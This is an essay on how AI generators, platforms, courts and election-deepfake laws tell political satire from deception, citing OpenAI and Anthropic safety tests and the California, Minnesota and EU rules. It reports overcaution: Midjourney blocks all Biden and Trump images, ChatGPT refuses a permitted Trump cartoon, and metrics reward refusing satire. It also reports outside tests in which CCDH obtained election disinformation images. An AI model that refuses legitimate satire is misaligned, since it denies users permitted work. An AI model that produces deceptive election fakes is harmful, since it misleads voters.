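Written rules don't show what a service will make. OpenAI tested its image service with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated system scored the results. Each prompt could lead to a safe image, no image, or an unsafe image that reached the user. The table gives the results for political prompts. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Images 2.0 is the previous version.

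| Version | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of political prompts, but 282 is the smallest number that fits all nine percentages. If there were 282 prompts, the three versions let through one, two and three unsafe images. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in this column. Even for Sunburst, one failure in 282 is consistent with a true rate of almost 2% on prompts like these. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer failures, since most aren't trying to break the rules.

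The service therefore seems to rarely miss deception on this test, as far as an automated scorer can tell. The test can't measure how often the service wrongly restricts satire. Every prompt was supposed to break the rules and OpenAI counted every block as a success, so a service that refused everything would score a perfect 0% in the last column.

"Safe image" could also cover results that differ in how well they work as satire. If someone asks for a realistic picture of a senator asleep in a bathtub of money, a generator might return a cartoon of the senator, which could still be funny, or a picture of an anonymous man in a bathtub, which would ruin the joke.

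OpenAI treats satire itself as something to prevent on at least one subject, religion. Its "other" category of material to guard against includes "religious satire" and fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. Sunburst blocked 23.9% of the prompts in this category and showed unsafe images for 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't report separate figures for satire, but blocking a joke about a religious figure would improve the score even if nobody could have mistaken it for a real event.

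*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's latest election test, in which the company gave Claude 300 harmful prompts, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 599 (99.8%).

The models made few errors of either kind on these prompts. But Anthropic reports one combined figure for each model, so readers can't tell whether Sonnet's single mistake was a wrongful refusal or a missed deception. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for satire. Anthropic doesn't mention satire, and its examples are fairly easy to sort into harmful and legitimate. A request for a fake speech by a real candidate could be either, depending on what the user plans to do with it, so a near-perfect score on clear cases doesn't show how Claude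 would handle it.

Claude did less well when the purpose emerged over a longer exchange. In simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. The tasks were different, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that a model can misjudge a conversation even when it has all of it.

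A test of how a service handles satire would request the same scene several times, state a different purpose each time, and report the refusals for each purpose separately. Neither company has published results from such a test. The results they have published come from their own staff, who chose the prompts and decided what counted as a good answer.

### Earlier outside tests and single refusals

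Outside testers have also struggled to decide what counts as a failure. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that in early 2024 the campaign group CCDH tried to make election disinformation with popular image generators and succeeded in 41% of its attempts overall and 65% of those on Midjourney. The images included Biden in a hospital bed, Trump in a jail cell and ballots in a dumpster. These rates are too old to describe current services.

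A picture of Trump in a jail cell could be a fake news photograph or an editorial cartoonist's joke. CCDH counted it as a failure if the generator made the picture, which is reasonable if the standard is what some viewers might believe. If the standard were the user's intent, making the picture would be a failure only when the user meant to deceive.

Midjourney responded by blocking images of Biden and Trump. Holz said he didn't want to "spend all of my time trying to police political speech". When GZERO asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands, Midjourney's automated moderator refused. The block presumably let fewer deceptive images through, but it did so by refusing nearly everything, including a picture that would have been hard to object to.

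ChatGPT also refused a request that OpenAI's stated policy seemed to permit. In spring 2025, after OpenAI had said it would allow images of public figures who hadn't opted out, a GZERO Media writer asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Trump. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't create images of real people, including public figures. The writer still concluded that its safeguards against political content were weak. One refusal doesn't show how often this happened, but ChatGPT could both refuse permitted requests and have weak safeguards if its decisions depended heavily on how people worded their requests.

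### Models that run without a service

All these rules and tests concern companies that run a model for their users. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but there is no account history, no separate monitor and no company to ask a question or review a complaint. The generated file won't have a company's watermark unless the software adds one and the user leaves it there.

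A service's error rate is hard to translate into an effect on the public because people it refuses can use other tools. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a service for fake clips of politicians, and 20 of them mean to deceive. The service refuses 18 of the deceivers and 49 of the 980 satirists. Half of the refused deceivers then make their clips with a model on their own computers. The service has missed only 10% of the deceptive requests, but 11 of the 20 deceptive clips, or 55%, still get made. Nobody knows how many people would switch in practice.

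Some satirists whose requests are refused would also switch to generators they can run on their own computers. Whether a clip gets made would then depend partly on whether its maker has a good enough computer and the patience to set up the software, which are unrelated to whether the clip is a joke. A platform that receives one of these clips would have no generator company to ask about its origin, even if such a company would have been willing to cooperate.

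### Companies that both generate and distribute

Google has AI tools and owns YouTube, Meta has AI tools and owns Facebook and Instagram, and Musk's company runs both Grok and X. When one company both generates and hosts an item, leaving the decision to the platform means the same company decides later. It could in principle compare the prompt used to make the item with the caption posted alongside it.

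Some information passes from the generator to the platform where the content is posted. The most common kind is a mark in the file, like the signs that let Meta put its "AI Info" label on images automatically. OpenAI linked the two more closely in Sora, which was both a video generator and an app where people watched the results. Digital Watch reports that the company had internal image and audio search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. Together with the creator's name in the watermark, these tools could connect an anonymous copy to the account that made the video. They would not show whether the creator was joking, but a reviewer with access to her prompts might then find out.

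An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* let people who signed in with X bring their X profile and post history into their xAI account. A generator with that history would have one of the signals that normally only platforms have. Users had to choose to share the data, so a deceiver with a revealing history could decline.

When a user publicly asks the Grok account on X to alter a picture, the request and the result appear in the same thread, where moderators and other users can read both. A request to "make him look ridiculous" would then be public evidence of what the user wanted. The request doesn't accompany the picture if someone downloads and reposts it, or if the user made it in Grok's private chat.

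Running both Grok and X has also let the company choose where to intervene. After users made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, it changed what the generator would produce instead of relying on X's moderators to find the results. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the new limits stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user on X. This was another blanket rule about a type of image, so Grok didn't have to judge anyone's purpose.

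It is unclear whether Google, Meta or SpaceXSI gives its moderators the private prompts, rejected drafts or stated purposes behind posts. Sharing this material would help most when people post their own clips on a platform run by the company whose generator they used. However, a comedian's private drafts, including jokes she decided were too cruel to publish, could then count against the joke she posted.

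## What courts and laws require of whoever judges satire

If the mayor sued the comedian in an American court, how a reasonable viewer would understand the posted clip would probably matter more than the comedian's rejected drafts. US judges developed this test for printed jokes. Legislators have since written it into rules on election deepfakes, and in 2024 California required large platforms to apply it within 72 hours.

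### The reasonable reader

The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake advert for the drink Campari in which the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom called it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advert as a description of real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award.

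Larry Flynt, Hustler's publisher, left little doubt about his intent when he said under oath that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity. The Court accepted that such a motive can decide other kinds of lawsuits, but not one about public debate over a public figure. Falwell needed to show that Hustler had made a false statement of fact, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If no reasonable reader would believe a joke, it contains no such statement, even if its author hates the target.

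Copyright law has a similar test. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a dispute over a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court asked whether people could reasonably perceive the song as a parody.

The maker's state of mind can still matter. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court considered a satirical newspaper story in which a judge had a six-year-old locked up over a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed the story, but the court held that this was not enough, because the test was whether a reasonable reader could take it as fact. The officials who sued also had to show that the newspaper knew readers might do so, or recklessly ignored the risk. On this approach, the court considers what the maker expected viewers to understand, not whether she was trying to be funny.

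*The Onion* defended the reasonable-reader test in a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court in *Novak v. City of Parma*. In 2016, Anthony Novak had made a Facebook page that imitated the page of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised jobs and discouraged minorities from applying. When the department warned the public about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto it and deleted comments that pointed out the joke. He took the page down after about 12 hours. Police arrested him for disrupting their work, a jury acquitted him, and he sued.

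*The Onion* argues in its brief that parody works by fooling readers for a moment, so that they notice the joke and then look harder at whatever it imitates. A disclaimer at the top would prevent this. *The Onion* says a reasonable reader doesn't need one, and that the law should use that reader as its standard rather than the most gullible one. Some readers do miss the joke. In 2012 a Chinese state newspaper reported as real news that *The Onion* had named Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive.

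The brief is advocacy from a publication that sells unlabelled satire. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left in place an appeals court ruling that the officers were immune from Novak's lawsuit. The case was difficult partly because Novak had deleted the comments, perhaps to stay in character or perhaps to keep people fooled. The appeals court found no earlier case that clearly protected what he did.

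The reasonable-reader test is compatible with Poe's law, because a parody can be lawful even though someone will believe it. Judges don't need to measure how many people were fooled, but they have to imagine a typical reader and may imagine someone much like themselves.

A reasonable reader takes the setting into account, so the answer can change when someone reposts an item. Hustler's readers could see the small print and the rest of the magazine. The comedian's followers know her channel, but the volunteer's readers see only "He finally admits it", which the volunteer knows is a false statement of fact. Under ordinary defamation law, the mayor would have a much better case against the volunteer than against the comedian, although the file is the same. He would still have to show that the post damaged his reputation.

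### What a court can find out

Flynt's admission shows one advantage courts have over platforms and generators. A court can make people answer questions under oath, and lying in reply is a crime. A lawyer for the mayor could demand the comedian's prompts and messages and question her about them. Her own lawyer could call followers to testify that they got the joke.

Each side in a lawsuit also has a reason to check the other's evidence. In a Minnesota case about election deepfakes, the state submitted a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University expert on deception and technology. The opposing lawyers discovered that it cited studies that didn't exist. Hancock had used an AI model while drafting the declaration, and the judge refused to consider it. A moderator working alone probably wouldn't have looked up the studies.

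Falwell's case ended more than four years after the advert appeared, and Novak's ended almost seven years after he posted his page, which was up for half a day. At that pace, courts can compensate someone or deter future deception, but they can't stop people from believing a clip in the days before an election.

California's legislators knew that they were giving platforms a harder job than courts have. In an April 2024 analysis, an Assembly committee expected that deciding "at scale" what to block or label would be considerably harder than deciding one case at a time in court. X Corp., the owner of X, quotes the analysis in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which it filed in its challenge to one of the state's laws.

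### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in September 2024, less than two months after saying the altered Harris advert should be illegal. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election media, including those who reposted it. AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California.

The two laws defined "materially deceptive" content in nearly the same way, as digitally created or altered audio or video that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it showed. This definition depends on how viewers would understand the content. The laws also added conditions about harm, such as whether the content was reasonably likely to damage a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.

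| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Large platforms | People who distributed or republished the content |
| Main duty | Answer a user's report within 36 hours, and remove or label covered content within 72 | Not to distribute covered content |
| Satire and parody | Exempt, with no label required and no definition | Exempt only with a prescribed label |
| Who could sue | Candidates, election and elected officials, and government lawyers | Almost anyone who received the content |
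| Ruling in August 2025 | Conflicts with Section 230, a federal law | Violates the First Amendment |

The two exemptions would have treated a clip reposted without its label differently. If the mayor had been running for governor when the volunteer posted the comedian's clip unlabeled, the volunteer would have lost the exemption under AB 2839. Under AB 2655, he could have argued that the clip still "constitutes satire or parody", because that exemption described the content, not his use of it. If the platform had disagreed and removed his post, it would also have had to find and remove any "identical or substantially similar" deceptive content, and then decide whether the exemption protected the comedian's original.

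### The ruling on compulsory labels

Kohls, who made the Harris video, and *The Babylon Bee* challenged AB 2839, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who reposts political jokes. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked most of the law in October 2024. He ruled against all of it on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

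California's lawyers argued that the law didn't cover satire, because a parody isn't presented as an authentic record. That is close to the reasoning in *Falwell*. But the state had earlier told the same court that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it was real. Mendez held that content needed to appear authentic only "in some respect", and that an AI copy of a politician's voice was enough. On that reading, the comedian's clip would be covered because the mayor's voice was convincing, even if no reasonable viewer would believe the part about the wetlands.

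Satirists could avoid this risk only by adding a label saying the media had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The law required text so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many videos. Mendez held that the label "would kill the joke" and that requiring it was compelled speech.

The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez thought the remaining law would require labels from satirists but not from people who used fake media to deceive. California had shown no special interest in labelling satire.

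The judge objected to the label being compulsory and burdensome, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the experiments in which a publisher's own humour label reduced belief. Kohls had put "PARODY" in his title without any law requiring it. The ruling also doesn't stop a platform from asking makers whether a clip is a joke and showing the answer, since the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

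Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the robocalls that used a fake Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content has to use the least restrictive means available. He thought the state could instead rely on defamation law, pay for public education or ban only lies about matters such as when and where to vote.

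The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also rejected the argument that an intent to deceive voters puts speech outside the First Amendment. Judge Mendez relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which involved a man who lied about receiving a military medal. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies, and that the exceptions, such as fraud, usually require a specific harm. A court could therefore find that the volunteer meant to deceive people and still have no power to punish him. This makes a judge's task easier than a moderator's in one respect, because in many cases the judge doesn't have to separate jokes from lies.

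Part of the reasoning depends on platforms countering deepfakes well, which they have often failed to do. California's expert had said that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that tools such as Community Notes and Grok were already working at scale, and Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence that such alternatives were ineffective. But Community Notes had not added a timely note to Musk's copy of the Harris video, the clip at the centre of the case. That failure is the kind of evidence the state needed, though one case doesn't prove that notes are useless.

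Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could reliably say whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. The state had studied that video for a year by then, while AB 2655 would have given a platform three days to decide.

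The order prevents California from enforcing AB 2839 against the three named plaintiffs, but it doesn't protect other satirists. They could cite the order's reasoning, under which the whole law is invalid, but other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision.

### The ruling on platforms

Mendez had already ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on 5 August 2025, for different reasons. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Mendez held that deciding whether to remove a post is part of publishing and that adding a label is similar to editing. A state law that penalises a platform for getting those decisions wrong therefore conflicts with Section 230. He didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

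The ruling does not depend on how well platforms can recognise satire. It leaves them free, under state laws of this kind, to judge satire badly or not to judge it at all.

Generators may not have the same protection. Section 230 covers information from another "information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A service that generates the mayor's voice and face on request looks at least partly responsible for the result. Courts have hardly tested this, but a company that runs both kinds of service could be immune for hosting a clip but liable for generating it. That would give it another reason to be stricter as a generator than as a platform.

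### What a platform tells a court about judging satire

X Corp. says in its brief that AB 2655 would require "individualized assessments" of whether people meant their statements earnestly or satirically. The company would have to train its reviewers to recognise parody, predict what a reasonable person would believe, and estimate whether a post would hurt a candidate. It expects this would lead to the removal of lawful speech by Kohls, *The Babylon Bee* and others.

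Three of its examples show why the decisions would be hard:

- The Republican National Committee posted an AI-made video that imagined disasters in a second Biden term. Its description said that AI had generated it, and it may not have shown Biden doing or saying anything that he hadn't done.
- Eliot Higgins used AI to make pictures of police arresting Donald Trump. They could be commentary, but some viewers might have believed them.
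- Harris's campaign account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that criticism of Republicans as anti-union sometimes fits. It stopped just before he exempted himself and Trump.

The Vance clip is the hardest case for the law because every word in it was real. It could have misled more people than an absurd AI parody would, but it was unclear whether cutting a recording short made it "digitally modified" under the law.

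X Corp. also emphasises the volume of posts and reports it handles. People publish about 170 billion posts a year on X, and the company received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, or roughly 1.2 million a day. But those reports came from around the world and covered every kind of complaint, so far fewer must have been about fake videos of California politicians. The total number of posts is also less relevant because AB 2655 mostly required platforms to act on reported content.

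The brief's count of at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, which Mendez repeated, includes 539 county and city clerks, according to the company's own breakdown. The law classes clerks separately, as elections officials. Without them, the breakdown has about 330 candidates. The company assumed only two for each post, so the true number was probably higher, but a platform could still compile a list of them.

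X Corp. has an interest in making the task sound impossible, and its owner, Elon Musk, had reposted the video that Newsom promised to outlaw. X's own rules contradict part of its complaint. At the time of the repost, they exempted satire only if it did not cause "significant confusion", which required much the same prediction about viewers. X chose to make that judgement when no one could sue it for a mistake. Its objection in court is partly to the difficulty of the judgement and partly to being liable for mistakes.

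Under AB 2655, officials could sue a platform for leaving deceptive content up, but nobody could sue it for removing a joke. A platform that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore remove anything doubtful. The law would have pushed platforms to restrict satire wrongly even if their reviewers were good at recognising it.

*Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), by the conservative Christian legal group Alliance Defending Freedom, gives a similar account of Rumble, a smaller video platform. Users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and employees enforce Rumble's rules by watching videos and reading comments. Rumble says it knows of no software that can identify materially deceptive content. Its reviewers would have to find out what a campaign's issues were, what positions a candidate had taken and what the candidate had actually said.

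That list consists of background knowledge about politics, which a generator may have too. It doesn't include the poster's history, the audience or the replies, which supposedly make platforms better judges than generators. Rumble would still need information about the post to decide whether someone was joking, but the two companies' evidence suggests that seeing an account and its followers doesn't make these decisions easy.

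The group's brief also describes how the fact-checking site Snopes investigated a *Babylon Bee* story headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg". Snopes consulted 15 sources and found that the story had no basis in fact, but only later classified it as satire. Even with plenty of time, a fact-checker can correctly find that a story is false without recognizing it as satire.

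### California's case on appeal

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025 (No. 25-6138). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate the law. X Corp. and the other challengers filed their replies on 11 March.

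In the passages of its opening brief that X Corp. quotes, California argues mainly that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it gives them "no editorial discretion". If someone reports a political deepfake that meets the law's definition, the platform has to remove or label it, whatever the company thinks of it. California adds that platforms don't have to monitor posts on their own initiative and that any penalty would be for disobeying a statute.

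The state's argument that platforms would have no discretion would be more persuasive if the definition were easy to apply. A platform needs no discretion to remove a file that a court has already ruled unlawful. But under AB 2655 it would first have to decide whether a reasonable person would believe the clip and whether the clip was satire, and the state's own lawyers wouldn't say whether a reasonable person would believe the most famous example. X Corp. argues that a lack of discretion would count against the state anyway, because Section 230 exists to stop governments from dictating such choices. Mendez agreed, and his reading seems more natural, though the Ninth Circuit may disagree.

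The case was still pending in early July 2026, when the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) described the ruling as "now on appeal". The AB 2839 ruling does not seem to be before the Ninth Circuit, since Alliance Defending Freedom said in its March brief that its clients knew of no related cases there.

A win for California would not necessarily bring AB 2655 back. The challengers have also asked the Ninth Circuit to reject it under the First Amendment, and if the judges leave that question for Mendez, his ruling on AB 2839 suggests how he would answer it. Alliance Defending Freedom argues that neither the state nor its expert identified a single voter deceived by such content. In the AB 2839 case, however, Mendez treated the Biden robocalls as an actual example of deception. Those calls were not satire, and neither side has produced a count of people who believed a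 political parody.

### Hawaii, Minnesota and Arizona

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, restricted the reckless distribution of materially deceptive media about candidates during election season without a disclaimer. *The Babylon Bee* challenged that law too, and on 30 January 2026 the federal district court in Hawaii ruled against the law in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. Alliance Defending Freedom now cites the decision against California.

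Minnesota's law has fared better so far. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake close to an election, without the depicted person's consent, with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only deepfakes realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe them. It has no exception for satire, and a sincere satirist may well have the intent it requires.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked a federal judge to block the Minnesota law. The judge refused in January 2025, and an appeals court later upheld her decision. She found that Kohls had no standing to sue because no reasonable person would take his labelled parodies for real, so the law didn't threaten him. She also found that Franson, who shared such videos, had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. X Corp. filed its own challenge in April 2025.

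The two judges treated Kohls's Harris video differently. In Minnesota, his label helped to put him outside the scope of the state's law, while in California the video "falsely appeared authentic" because of the cloned voice. The cases raised different legal questions, and the Californian judge had the state's earlier statement that voters might believe the video, but two courts with sworn evidence and months to consider it still disagreed about what a reasonable person would make of the same clip. The Minnesota reasoning protects only people who keep the label, so it would have done little for someone who reposted the video without it, as Musk did.

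The National Law Review opinion piece recommends Arizona's approach. In the 90 days before an election, one Arizona law requires creators of deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes of candidates to disclose the use of AI, with penalties starting at $10 a day. It exempts satire and parody. A second law lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation, and the court must rule on urgent requests within two business days.

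The article says that Arizona's laws satisfy the Constitution, but it cites no court that has tested them. The second law is still a useful idea because it lets a judge hear both sides and decide quickly. The question is also easier, since a judge could declare within two days that the mayor never gave the wetlands speech, and the comedian would agree. This would show that the volunteer's caption was false without anyone having to decide what the comedian or the volunteer intended.

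### The EU's rule for evidently satirical work

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires the "deployer" of a system that makes a deepfake, meaning the person who uses the system, to disclose that the content is artificial. A separate paragraph requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read.

The rule is softer for work that is "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Its maker still has to disclose that AI-made content exists, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the closing credits might be enough for a television sketch. This avoids the screen-filling text that Mendez criticised most in California's label, but disclosure is still compulsory, and an American court might reject it for that reason. The European Commission has been developing a voluntary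 code of practice on labelling. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon, which would interrupt a joke less than a sentence would.

The word "evidently" makes this mainly a test of how the work appears to others. A deadpan satirist whose purpose is sincere but hard to see would have to give the fuller disclosure. The Act's definition of a deepfake is also wider than California's definition of deceptive content, because it covers media that would falsely appear authentic "to a person", who need not be reasonable. Read literally, it would cover almost any realistic parody, since under Poe's law someone is likely to mistake the parody for the real thing.

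Article 50(4) is less useful when someone reposts a clip, because it applies only to deployers. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The comedian is probably a deployer if she earns money from her channel, but an amateur who made the same clip for fun might not be. The volunteer would not be, because he only downloaded a finished video and wrote a caption.

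The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. A platform that marked both posts as AI-made would follow that suggestion. The volunteer's readers would then learn that the footage was fake, but not that it had begun as a joke.
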